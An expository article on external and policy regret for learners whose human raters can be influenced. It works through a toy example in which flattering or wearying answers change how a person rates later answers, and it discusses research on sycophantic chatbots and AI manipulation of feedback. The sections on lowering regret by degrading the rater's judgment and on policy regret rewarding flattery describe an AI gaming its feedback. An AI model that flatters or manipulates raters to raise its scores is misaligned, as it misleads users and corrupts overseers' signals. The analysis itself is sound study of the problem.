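# External regret, policy regret and learners that influence their human raters

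## Measuring a learner by regret when a person supplies the loss

In machine learning, regret is the difference between the total loss a learner incurs over a series of decisions and the loss it would have incurred by following some alternative course of action. A loss is a number that measures how bad one decision was, so a small regret means the learner did nearly as well as the alternative. The measure comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning in which algorithms act, receive feedback and adjust in a continuing cycle, without a separate training period beforehand. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces the idea to the statistician L. J. Savage in 1951. Savage disliked the word "regret" because he found it emotionally charged and thought it would mislead people into supposing that the loss necessarily becomes known.

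People now supply the losses for many AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way to train language models, raters judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes such a model as optimised to generate responses that the human rater endorses. But what a system tells a person may change how that person later rates it. If it does, the loss of an alternative action has two possible meanings. It can be the loss the person would assign as they are now, or the loss they would have assigned had the system acted differently.

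The learner is the system that chooses actions and adjusts, and the rater is the person who scores it. The rater's state is whatever in the person determines how they rate an action at a given time, such as preferences, beliefs, mood or trust. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use "cognitive state" in the same wide sense. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use "rater state" more narrowly, for the affect, attention and regulation of a paid annotator at work.

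### Rounds, losses and benchmarks

A learner acts for T rounds. In round t, it picks an action a_t from a fixed set and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Most textbooks write the loss as a function of the current action alone. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write it instead as f_t(a_1, ..., a_t), a function of all the learner's actions so far, and assume that the environment fixed all these functions before the first round. This assumption loses no generality because each function already contains a response to every possible history. For a human rater, the functions amount to an enormous table of the rating the person would give to the last answer in every sequence they might have received, and nobody, including the rater, has that table.

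In each round, the learner sees only the loss of the answer it gave, given the history it had produced. Theorists call this bandit feedback. Under full-information feedback, the learner would also see the loss that every other answer would have received given that same history.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark. When the loss depends only on the current action, the formula for a single fixed alternative u is

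Regret_T(u) = f_1(a_1) + ... + f_T(a_T) − (f_1(u) + ... + f_T(u)).

Orabona introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. The natural benchmark is the single number that would have given the smallest total loss if guessed every round, which is the average of all the secret numbers. A player cannot know that average in advance, but one who always guesses the average of the numbers seen so far has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, whatever the numbers are. That bound is about 0.22 per round after 100 rounds and about 0.004 per round after 10,000.

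Regret is sublinear when the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round tends to zero or below. Theorists call a learner with this property "no-regret", which is slightly misleading because its total regret may keep growing. Regret also measures performance only relative to a benchmark, so a learner can do badly and still have almost no regret if every alternative in the benchmark does badly too.

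Much therefore depends on the comparator class, the set of alternatives whose best member is the benchmark. The usual class contains only the sequences that repeat one action in every round, so three possible actions give three comparators. If the class instead contains every possible sequence of actions, three actions over 100 rounds give 3^100 comparators, roughly 5 × 10^47. Work on reinforcement learning often uses a class between these two, all rules that assign an action to each state of the environment. With three actions and three states, there are 27 such rules. Adding comparators never makes the benchmark easier to match.

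### Environments that respond to the learner

An environment is oblivious if its loss in each round depends on the learner's current action but not on earlier ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of weather forecasting, since no forecast changes the weather. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) uses an investor whose trades are too small to move the market. The loss functions f_t can vary by any amount from round to round, provided the learner's past actions don't affect how they vary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that annotators under sustained strain come to judge outputs differently, though their paper only proposes a way to test this hypothesis and contains no data on real raters. If working conditions alone cause the strain, the ratings drift but the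 environment is still oblivious.

An adaptive environment is one whose losses may depend on what the learner did before. Between the two extremes stand environments with a memory bound m, where only the last m past actions, together with the current one, can affect the loss. In symbols,

f_t(a_1, ..., a_t) = f_t(b_1, ..., b_{t−m−1}, a_{t−m}, ..., a_t)

for any earlier actions b that one cares to substitute. Setting m = 0 gives the oblivious case, and dropping the bound altogether gives the general adaptive one. If the investor pays a fixed commission on every change of stock, today's loss depends on yesterday's holding, and m is 1. Conventions differ here. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) counts the current action among the m, so the same investor would have m = 2 in that paper.

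A hard cut-off is an idealisation that probably fits people poorly. In their 2018 paper, Arora and colleagues concede that the assumption is somewhat stringent and that ideally the whole past would matter, with older actions counting for less.

The literature calls the source of the losses an "adversary", and by these definitions a rater whom the learner can influence is an adaptive adversary. The term does not imply hostility. McMahan (2014), in *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning*, notes that the adversary "need not be malicious" and might draw the losses from a probability distribution. The 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues allows the adversary any strategy, and the 2018 paper on repeated games studies one that pursues its own interests with no wish to harm the learner. The word comes from worst-case analysis, where a guarantee that holds against a hostile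 opponent also holds against any other. "Reactive", which Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors list as a synonym for "adaptive", suits a person better. These papers take their examples from weather, markets and trading fees, so applying the term to a human rater is an inference from their definitions. The inference requires only that the learner's earlier answers can change the person's later ratings.

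In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which affirmed what they had done, and others to a version that did not. Compared with the others, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. This is evidence that a chatbot can change the people who rate it, but they rated the same conversation that had changed them, so the experiment does not show whether flattery today raises the ratings of an answer next week.

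*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on this point. The researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most talked with an assigned AI system every other day, while a control group used none. Participants' sense of being understood by the AI rose from session to session, and it started higher and climbed more steeply with a sycophantic system than with a neutral one. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so any carryover must have been in the participants. The increases were small, though, and other session measures, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly. Human raters therefore seem to have a memory in the technical sense, but the study doesn't justify assuming large changes in their ratings.

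### Influence and manipulation

Influence here means any difference that the learner's actions make to the rater's state, measured against a stated baseline. The simplest baseline is the person's initial state. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find it inadequate because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes do them good, as when a news service keeps a reader informed. They describe another approach, which estimates how the person would have changed without the system. Experiments also need a baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues compare the sycophantic system mainly with a neutral one, so the influence they report is the difference flattery makes among people who all talk to an AI.

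Manipulation is influence that one judges illegitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The report contrasts it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), manipulation deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues sorts such accounts along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and reports no consensus on which belong in a definition. For example, manipulation may not have to be harmful. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations by exploiting people's inertia, and some would call that beneficial manipulation.

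None of these properties appears in f_t(a_1, ..., a_t). The function gives the rating that follows a certain history, but not whether the person knew what was happening to them or changed their mind for good reasons. A regret computed from such functions can therefore show influence at most, and someone has to use other information to judge whether that influence was manipulation.

### Regret as a standard of judgment

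Developers who train systems on human ratings seldom compute regret. In RLHF as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it, raters compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to assign scores, and the developers tune the language model to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This procedure has no comparator. Regret would also be hard to compute for a real rater, because it can require ratings for answers that the learner never showed.

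This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Orabona stresses that even in pure online learning, an algorithm does not need to know the comparator or its own regret to guarantee that the regret stays low. Savage's worry about the word "regret" applies here too, because the quantity exists whether or not anyone finds it out. We can therefore use a notion of regret as an external standard for how well a learner does, and ask which kinds of behaviour towards the rater would meet it. Whether a given training method tends to produce that behaviour is a separate question.

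### A running example

In this example, a learner answers one person for 100 rounds. Each answer is candid, flattering or wearying, and the person rates it between 0 and 1. The person starts out unflattered, and after that their state depends only on the previous answer. A candid answer leaves them unflattered, a flattering one leaves them flattered, and a wearying one leaves them dulled. The ratings are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

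| Rater's state | Rating of a candid answer | Rating of a flattering answer | Rating of a wearying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflattered | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Flattered | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dulled | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The loss is 1 minus the rating and depends only on the current and previous answers, so this is an adaptive environment with m = 1. An unflattered person prefers candour to flattery. One flattering answer reverses that preference and also slightly raises their rating of candour. A dulled person rates every answer 0.1, including the candid answer that returns them to the unflattered state. The baseline for influence is the unflattered state, where the person starts and remains if every answer is candid.

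Three constant courses of action are open to the learner.

| Answer given in every round | Rating in round 1 | Rating in each of rounds 2 to 100 | Total rating | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
| Wearying | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |

No sequence that mixes candour and flattery does better than constant flattery. A learner can get the top rating of 0.9 only if it flattered the person in the previous round, so it cannot get that rating in round 1. Starting with candour instead of flattery raises the round 1 rating by 0.2 but lowers the highest possible rating in round 2 from 0.9 to 0.6.

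The most similar published example is a two-state problem in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. An AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing, and its latest choice determines whether he is his natural self or a conspiracy theorist. Natural Bob rates the exposure at −100, and converted Bob rates it at 100. Carroll and colleagues point out that the story can be changed without changing the mathematics, and that some versions make the influence look desirable. The same is true of the flattered rater. If we replace "flattering" with "demanding" and "flattered" with "practised" but keep every number, the table describes a pupil who at first resents difficult explanations and later prizes them, and a good teacher gets the highest total.

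Turning these totals into a regret requires deciding which alternatives to compare against and which rater those alternatives meet. The alternatives could be the three constant policies, the 27 rules that assign an answer to each state, or all possible sequences of answers. To see why the choice of rater matters, suppose the learner has flattered a person for 49 rounds. That person would rate a candid answer in round 50 at 0.7, but would have rated it at 0.6 after 49 candid answers. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), external regret appends the fixed action to the current trajectory, while policy regret replays the episode from the beginning. With an oblivious rater, both procedures give the same number.

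## How external regret treats influence on the rater

To compute external regret, we keep everything the learner really did before a given round and change only its action in that round. Because a learner may choose at random, write A_1, ..., A_T for the actions it happens to take. With fixed actions as the comparator class, the definition in the 2012 paper by Arora and colleagues is

max over y of E[(f_1(A_1) − f_1(y)) + (f_2(A_1, A_2) − f_2(A_1, y)) + ... + (f_T(A_1, ..., A_T) − f_T(A_1, ..., A_{T−1}, y))],

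where y runs through the fixed actions and E is the average over the learner's random choices.

### Reading the formula

Each bracket covers one round. Its first term is the loss of the learner's answer, given all the learner's earlier answers. Its second term is the loss y would have received in that round after the same earlier answers. Both losses therefore come from the same rater in the same state, which the learner's actual answers produced. The sum of the brackets is the regret against y, and the maximum selects the y with the largest regret.

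In the formula, y is chosen by its average result, before the learner's random choices are known. In another version, y is chosen after they are known. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls the first version pseudo-regret and notes that it can't exceed the second. The two are equal for a learner that always gives the same kind of answer.

Suppose the learner in the running example is candid for 49 rounds, flatters the person in round 50 and then goes back to candour. The flattering answer gets 0.4 where a candid one would have got 0.6. In round 51 the flattered person rates the learner's candid answer 0.7, 0.1 more than usual. The comparator's candid answer in round 51 also gets 0.7, because the same flattered person rates it, so the extra 0.1 cancels. The external regret against candour is therefore 0.2, although the learner's total is only 0.1 lower than it would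 have been with candour throughout. Whenever the learner's answer matches the comparator's, the round adds nothing to the regret, whatever state the person is in.

Arora and colleagues object that the benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the learner's original actions while the learner "somehow manages to secretly play" different ones. They find it unclear why anyone should want to compare a learner with that. The benchmark adds up one-round departures from the real history. Each departure is possible by itself, but no single course of action could combine them all. After 49 flattering answers, a learner could give a candid one and get 0.7 for it, but it could not get 0.7 for candour again in the next round, because the person would by then be unflattered.

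Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012) argue in *On the Impossibility of Achieving No Regrets in Repeated Games* that the no-regret property rests on the strong assumption that each player treats the opponents as unresponsive. Okumura (2025), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, stresses that the guarantee is not weak, since it holds for any sequence of events, but objects that the comparison need not match any alternative the learner really had. These arguments concern games and markets, but Slivkins also applies the term "adaptive adversary" to ordinary users. One of his examples is an algorithm that changes readers' preferences through the news articles it selects. He calls the benchmark the "best-observed arm", meaning the action, or arm, that looks best on the costs that actually arose.

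### Three constant learners

The table applies the formula to the three constant courses of action in the running example. It uses ratings instead of losses, so regret is the best alternative's total minus the learner's total.

| Answer the learner gives in all 100 rounds | Learner's total rating | Total for candour, same history | Total for flattery, same history | Total for wearying answers, same history | External regret |
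|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 60 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Flattering | 89.5 | 69.9 | 89.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Wearying | 10 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10 | 0.5 |

A learner that is always candid faces an unflattered person in every round. That person would have rated flattery at 0.4 each time, so candour scores 20 points higher in total. A learner that always flatters faces a flattered person from round 2 on. That person rates flattery at 0.9 and would have rated candour at 0.7, so flattery scores 19.6 points higher in total. Both learners have zero external regret despite following opposite policies, because each policy is judged by the ratings of the person it produced.

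The flattering learner collects 29.5 more points than the candid one, all because of its influence on the rater. The extra points don't lower its external regret, and changing the rater doesn't raise it. The same is true of the demanding teacher, whose numbers are identical.

In this example, each policy looks best while the learner follows it. Slivkins describes the opposite case, where a learner that always plays arm 1 would have found arm 2 much better, and one that always plays arm 2 might have found arm 1 better. People who tire of whatever they get most often would create this situation. Neither constant policy would then have low external regret, even if both led to good ratings.

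A stricter measure, swap regret, also compares the learner with versions of itself that replaced, say, every flattering answer with a candid one and left the rest alone. This doesn't help with influence because, as Arora and colleagues pointed out in 2012, the replacements still face an adversary who reacted to the original actions. If a learner always flatters, replacing its flattering answers means replacing every answer, so its swap regret is also zero.

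### The tipping point between candour and flattery

Now suppose the learner mixes candour and flattery and never gives a wearying answer. Let p be the share of flattering answers. A person is flattered exactly when the previous answer was flattering, so apart from the first round they are flattered in a share p of the rounds and unflattered in the rest. A candid answer inserted into every round of this history would have an average rating of

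(1 − p) × 0.6 + p × 0.7 = 0.6 + 0.1p,

and a flattering answer would have an average of

(1 − p) × 0.4 + p × 0.9 = 0.4 + 0.5p.

The two are equal when 0.2 = 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5. Candour looks better when p is below 0.5, and flattery looks better when it is above.

The tipping point is one half because candour's lead with an unflattered person (0.2) happens to equal flattery's lead with a flattered one. In general, the tipping point is candour's lead divided by the sum of the two leads. If a flattered person rated flattery at 0.8 instead of 0.9, flattery's lead would shrink to 0.1 and the tipping point would rise to two thirds.

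A learner that adjusts towards whatever has scored best will therefore tend to keep giving the kind of answer it starts with. The simplest rule of this kind is Follow the Leader. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines it as choosing in each round the action with the highest total so far. Suppose the learner sees how the person would have rated every answer. If its first three answers are flattering, the totals are 2.2 for flattery and 2.0 for candour, and the learner flatters for the remaining 97 rounds. If its first three answers are candid, the totals are 1.8 for candour and 1.2 for flattery, and it stays candid for the remaining rounds. The first three answers thus determine how the person rates answers for the rest of the exchange, and the learner's external regret is low either way.

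Follow the Leader has no general guarantee. Hartline shows that an opponent can force a regret of at least one half per round on any learner that doesn't randomise. Exponential weights is safer. It makes an action more probable as that action's past total payoff grows. Its expected regret per round is at most 2√((ln k)/T) for k actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, or about 0.02 for three actions over 10,000 rounds. Hartline states this for a "stateless" model, in which actions have no effect on later payoffs, but Slivkins remarks that guarantees relative to the best-observed arm often carry over to adaptive adversaries with very little extra work. Low external regret is thus achievable even with a person who changes, but the guarantee doesn't determine which of the two regimes the learner ends up in.

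p determines how the alternatives score, but the learner's own total also depends on the order of its answers. For example, two learners could each give 50 candid and 50 flattering answers. The first alternates, starting with candour. Its flattering answers always go to an unflattered person and its candid ones nearly always go to a flattered one, so it scores only 54.9 points. The second gives all its candid answers first and scores 74.5. In both cases the best alternative is constant candour, which scores 64.9, so the first learner has a regret of 10 and the second a regret of −9.6.

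The second learner's negative regret is a partial exception to the claim that a learner earns no credit for its influence. This learner changes the person halfway through and changes its answers to match. It beats the benchmark because no fixed answer suits both the earlier and the later person. The usual no-regret standard is pass or fail, and by that standard the second learner does no better than the learners that were candid or flattering throughout. But if a developer tried to make external regret as low as possible, a learner could improve its score by changing the person partway through.

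### Lowering regret by worsening the alternatives

Regret is the difference between the learner's loss and the loss of its competitors, the alternatives it is compared with. Arora and colleagues (2012) point out that a designer can try to reduce regret by making the learner's own loss small, or can "cheat" by making the competitors' losses large. They imagine an algorithm that finds an action after which the adversary always assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. If the algorithm keeps repeating that action, its loss grows at the same rate as its competitors' losses, so its total regret levels off at a constant. They conclude that such an algorithm is only learning "how to make its competitors look bad".

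In the running example, the wearying answer leaves the person dulled, and a dulled person rates every answer 0.1. If the learner gives this answer every round, it scores 0.5 points less than a candid answer would have in round 1, when the person is still unflattered. From round 2 on, a candid answer would also have scored 0.1, so external regret is 0.5 after both 100 and 10,000 rounds. The learner therefore counts as no-regret, although it collects only 10 points in 100 rounds and a single candid answer would have returned the person to the unflattered state.

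Candour, the comparator here, totals 10.5, but a learner that was actually candid from the start would have totalled 60. The 49.5-point difference is the damage the wearying answers did to the person. External regret doesn't include it because the damage lowers the learner's total and the comparator's total equally. The extra 0.1 after a single flattering answer cancelled in the same way.

Few algorithms would search for such an action. Follow the Leader would abandon it after one round, since candour is then 0.5 points ahead. The danger is greater for a system optimised directly for low external regret, because it can succeed by ruining the person's judgment. In their 2018 paper on repeated games, Arora and colleagues construct an adversary against which a learner can keep its external regret low only by accepting very small payoffs.

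Alternatives can also get worse without the learner intending it. Okumura gives the example of an advertiser who bids in repeated auctions through a standard bandit algorithm. The advertiser privately values a slot at one of two amounts. The auctioneer first sets the minimum price halfway between them. At that price a high bid is profitable only if the advertiser has the higher valuation, so the algorithm's bids soon reveal which valuation the advertiser has. The auctioneer then moves the minimum price to just below that valuation and keeps it there. From then on, a high bid earns almost nothing and a low bid earns nothing. The algorithm rightly bids high, and its external regret is small because its own earlier bids have removed every better alternative from the comparison. Okumura proves that in his setting every algorithm with no external regret can be exploited in this way.

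### Where external regret is the right measure

If the person's ratings don't depend on earlier answers, the objection about impossible situations no longer applies. f_t then depends only on the current answer, the second term in each bracket becomes f_t(y), and the benchmark is exactly what the learner would have lost by giving answer y throughout. Arora and colleagues grant that regret then has "a simple and intuitive meaning". Slivkins extends this to cases where the learner's actions have some effect but do not much change the total loss of the best action.

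If changing the earlier answers can't shift any rating by more than ε, the benchmark is off by at most ε per round. This error doesn't shrink as the rounds go by, whereas a good algorithm's regret per round does. Even a small influence, such as the carryover that Ibrahim and colleagues measured in their three-week study, can therefore matter over many rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most about 0.02 per round, so an influence of 0.05 on the ratings could already cause an error larger than that bound.

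A practical argument for external regret is that a developer can hope to measure it. The developer needs to know how the same person, at the same point in the conversation, would rate several different answers. Asking the person to rate them side by side gives a fair estimate, even if reading the extra answers affects them a little. Policy regret scores an alternative on the history it would have produced. This requires what *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (2014) calls counterfactual feedback, which is information about how the adversary would have acted today if the learner had played differently in the past. Here the adversary is the rater, and a person who has had 49 flattering answers can't report how they would feel after 49 candid ones.

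In game theory, external regret also corresponds to coarse correlated equilibrium, a notion Slivkins credits to Moulin and Vial in 1978. A mediator draws one action for each player from a known joint distribution and privately recommends it to them. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation, while the others follow theirs. Correlated equilibrium is stricter because it lets players deviate after hearing their recommendations. *Correlated optimin* (2026) sets out this contrast formally.

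Hartline proves that in a repeated game, the players all have no external regret if and only if the empirical distribution of their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof takes one line because the two conditions are the same inequality, which compares what a player got with what a fixed action would have got against the other players' actual moves. This is the correct comparison for determining whether a player could have gained by deviating while everyone else carried on unchanged. Okumura notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, having no external regret also guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff in the long run.

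Repeated games also show that external regret leaves out how a player's moves affect the other player's later moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 0.2 per round for mutual defection and 0.6 for mutual cooperation. Two players who minimise external regret end up defecting. Two who play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, get 0.6 in every round, yet their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. External regret compares their payoff with what constant defection would have given them if their partner had kept cooperating, but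 a tit-for-tat partner would have stopped cooperating after round 1.

Unlike these players, a rater has no stake in the learner's score. The equilibrium holds only if every player passes the test, but the learner's external regret tests only the learner. A learner that always flatters passes because answering candidly would have raised its rating in round 1 but lowered it in every later round. The calculation leaves out what the rater gains or loses by being flattered.

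## How policy regret treats influence on the rater

Policy regret takes the learner's own history out of the benchmark and replays the exchange from the first round with the alternative in its place. With fixed actions as the comparator class, the definition that Arora and colleagues gave in 2012 becomes

E[f_1(A_1) + f_2(A_1, A_2) + ... + f_T(A_1, ..., A_T)] − min over y of (f_1(y) + f_2(y, y) + ... + f_T(y, ..., y)).

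### Reading the formula

The term before the minus sign is the learner's expected total loss, as in external regret, so only the benchmark differs. In round t, policy regret gives the alternative y a loss of f_t(y, ..., y), which is the loss when the rater has received only y. The benchmark needs no averaging because a fixed action is not random. For a larger comparator class, the sequence of answers that the alternative policy would have produced replaces the repeated y.

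The idea of policy regret predates the term. Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002), in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, studied applications in which actions have long-term effects or changing actions incurs a loss. They compared the learner first with a finite set of arbitrary strategies, then with strategies that have finitely many internal states. Arora and colleagues credit them with an algorithm that keeps policy regret low when the environment's memory is bounded and the learner sees the loss of every action. But according to Arora and colleagues, Merhav and his co-authors did not explain explicitly what was wrong with the standard definition of regret. Arora and colleagues made that criticism in their 2012 paper and introduced policy regret as the remedy.

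If the person's ratings don't depend on past answers, the two regrets are equal, because f_t then depends only on its last argument and f_t(A_1, ..., A_{t−1}, y) = f_t(y, ..., y) for every round t and every y.

When ratings do depend on past answers, subtracting one definition from the other shows what separates them. For any fixed y,

policy regret against y = external regret against y + E[D(y)],

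where D(y) adds up f_t(A_1, ..., A_{t−1}, y) − f_t(y, ..., y) over all rounds. D(y) is the extra loss that y suffers because it meets the person the learner produced and not the person y would have produced.

For the wearying learner compared with candour, D is 49.5 points, the damage that cancelled out of external regret. Policy regret includes this damage, so it is 50 points, while external regret is only 0.5.

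The candid learner's external regret against flattery is −20, because an unflattered person dislikes flattery. Constant flattery would have scored 40 with that person, but 89.5 with the person it would have produced. The difference, D, is again 49.5, which is a coincidence of the invented numbers, so the policy regret is −20 + 49.5 = 29.5. D therefore adds to regret both the damage the wearying learner did and the gain the candid learner missed by not flattering.

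### The running example under policy regret

The table compares the three constant learners and the two mixed ones from the discussion of the tipping point.

| Learner's answers over 100 rounds | Total rating | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 60 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Always flattering | 89.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wearying | 10 | 0.5 | 79.5 |
| Alternating, candid first | 54.9 | 10 | 34.6 |
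| 50 candid, then 50 flattering | 74.5 | −9.6 | 15 |

Constant flattery is the best fixed action, so every entry in the last column is 89.5 minus the learner's total. The learner can't change the 89.5, so it can't lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad. Changing the person halfway through no longer gives it an advantage either. The learner in the last row beat the external benchmark, but under policy regret it loses 0.3 points for each of its 50 candid rounds.

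Because the benchmark is constant, ranking learners by policy regret is the same as ranking them by total rating. Training a system to collect the highest total rating over a long interaction therefore also lowers its policy regret. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe recommender systems trained this way with reinforcement learning. The reward at each step is usually the user's engagement, which reflects the user's state at that moment, and the training maximises the sum of these rewards.

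This objective can also count against influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement at once but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A policy that never used clickbait would have kept their trust and collected more engagement in the long run, so a system that serves clickbait has high policy regret. Policy regret thus penalises influence that lowers later ratings and favours influence that raises them. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

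### In what sense policy regret requires manipulation

After T rounds, constant flattery totals 0.9T − 0.5 and constant candour totals 0.6T. The candid learner's policy regret is therefore 0.3T − 0.5, which is 29.5 after 100 rounds and 2,999.5 after 10,000. This regret grows linearly with T, so the candid learner fails the no-regret standard.

Suppose the comparator class contains a manipulative policy that earns v points per round in the long run, while no behavior without manipulation earns more than w < v per round. A learner that never manipulates then has policy regret of roughly (v − w)T or more over T rounds. A learner with sublinear policy regret has to earn close to v per round, which it can't do without manipulating.

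In the running example, the only rating above 0.7 is the 0.9 for flattering a person who is already flattered, so every other round falls at least 0.2 short of 0.9. A learner with policy regret R can have at most (R + 0.5)/0.2 such rounds. With a regret of 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, R is 100, and at most 502 answers can be anything but flattery. A learner that meets the standard can be candid now and then, but the share of its answers that are candid has to shrink towards zero.

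The requirement holds only under certain conditions. If flattery brought a one-off gain of 5 points, a candid learner's total regret would stop growing at 5, so the learner would still meet the standard. If a harmless policy also earned 0.9 per round, the learner could follow that instead. And if the comparator class left out flattery, candour would be the benchmark. The standard also doesn't imply that any learner can meet it in every environment.

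Over a long enough run, low policy regret requires a learner to influence its rater, even if the influence is slow and lowers ratings at first. For example, a person might rate candid answers at 0.6, the first ten flattering answers at 0.1 and each later flattering answer at 0.9. After ten rounds the flatterer is 5 points behind the candid learner, but it then gains 0.3 per round and takes the lead in round 27. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Converting him is worthwhile only if the system has at least three steps to collect his ratings.

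They also prove a general version for a deterministic world in which the person can be in one of two states and can't return once the system has changed them. If the best long-run average rating after the change exceeds the best average without it, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. Optimal here means having the highest total rating, and minimising policy regret leads to the same policies. The theorem shows that these policies influence the person, but not that the influence is manipulation.

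### Whether the comparator or the loss is at fault

A learner that was candid for 100 rounds has a policy regret of 29.5, though many people would say it did nothing wrong. Alignment researchers have discussed such cases mainly in terms of training objectives. Their disagreement, restated in terms of regret, is about which part of the calculation to change.

Some would change the comparator so that a learner doesn't fail for missing ratings it could have got only by changing the rater. One objective in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues fits this view. It maximises ratings, but only among policies under which the person develops as they would have without the system. If we treat constant candour as the baseline in the running example and limit the benchmark in the same way, the benchmark falls to 60 and the candid learner's regret falls to zero.

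Others would change the loss. If the ratings tracked the person's good, a policy that got higher ratings by changing the person would have done them more good, and a learner that ignored that policy would have served them worse. In the earlier example of the pupil who resents difficult explanations at first and prizes them later, the 29.5 points would then measure what the pupil misses when a tutor gives only easy explanations for 100 rounds. That tutor has no external regret, because the pupil has never practised and so prefers easy explanations. Only policy regret counts the value the pupil would later find in difficult ones. A comparator limited to policies that leave the pupil unchanged would also omit that value. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, which may be built mainly for their beneficial influence.

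Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, studies a setting where each of several people has an AI assistant that tries to learn their preferences, and one assistant may gain by interfering with another person's feedback. He defines an incentive to influence someone's actions as an incentive to manipulate if the influence lowers that person's utility, and as an incentive to cooperate if it raises their utility. If the loss in policy regret were the negative of the person's utility, manipulation in Ward's sense would always raise the manipulator's regret relative to the same conduct without the harm. But if we mistake ratings for utility, his definition would classify the flattery in the running example as cooperation, since it raises the ratings.

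Changing the comparator is easier to carry out, but it only lowers the benchmark and doesn't change how learners rank. With a benchmark of 60, the candid learner has a policy regret of 0 and the flatterer has −29.5. A learner no longer needs to flatter to reach zero regret, but flattery still gives the better score. To prevent it, a developer would also have to restrict what the learner may do, as the constrained objective does. Carroll and colleagues warn that such a constraint may be impractically cautious, because in most of their examples it makes doing nothing the only optimal policy.

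Changing the loss is difficult because nobody knows how to measure a person's good reliably. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find what they call a person's true reward function. One is to correct people's feedback for bias and for changes of mind, which requires a nearly perfect model of human error. The other is to put people in a state where their feedback is unbiased, perhaps one in which they are fully informed and calm, but no one can reliably produce such a state. They also question whether a single true reward function exists at all. A developer may therefore wait indefinitely for a correct loss, and using ratings in the meantime leaves the original problem unsolved.

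Ward proves a result that makes the second option look worse. If a manipulator can make any target behave in any way, and doesn't care which target behaves in which way, an observer learns nothing about the target's preferences from its behaviour, because the behaviour is the same whatever the preferences are. For example, if flattery leads people who need praise and people who need criticism to give the same rating of 0.9, a developer can't use those ratings to find out whom the flattery helped. Ward adds that the manipulation need not take place, as long as the observer can't tell whether it did. He concedes that real manipulators have less power and that some information would survive.

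### The same numbers for flattery and for teaching

Because the flatterer and the demanding tutor share all their numbers, policy regret can't distinguish manipulation from good teaching, and neither can external regret.

Carroll and colleagues develop this argument by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energised, and energised Diana wants to be nudged, even on future occasions when she is tired. Apart from the labels, the actions, states, transitions and numbers are the same as in the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Yet many people would go by the preferences Bob had before the influence and those Diana has after it.

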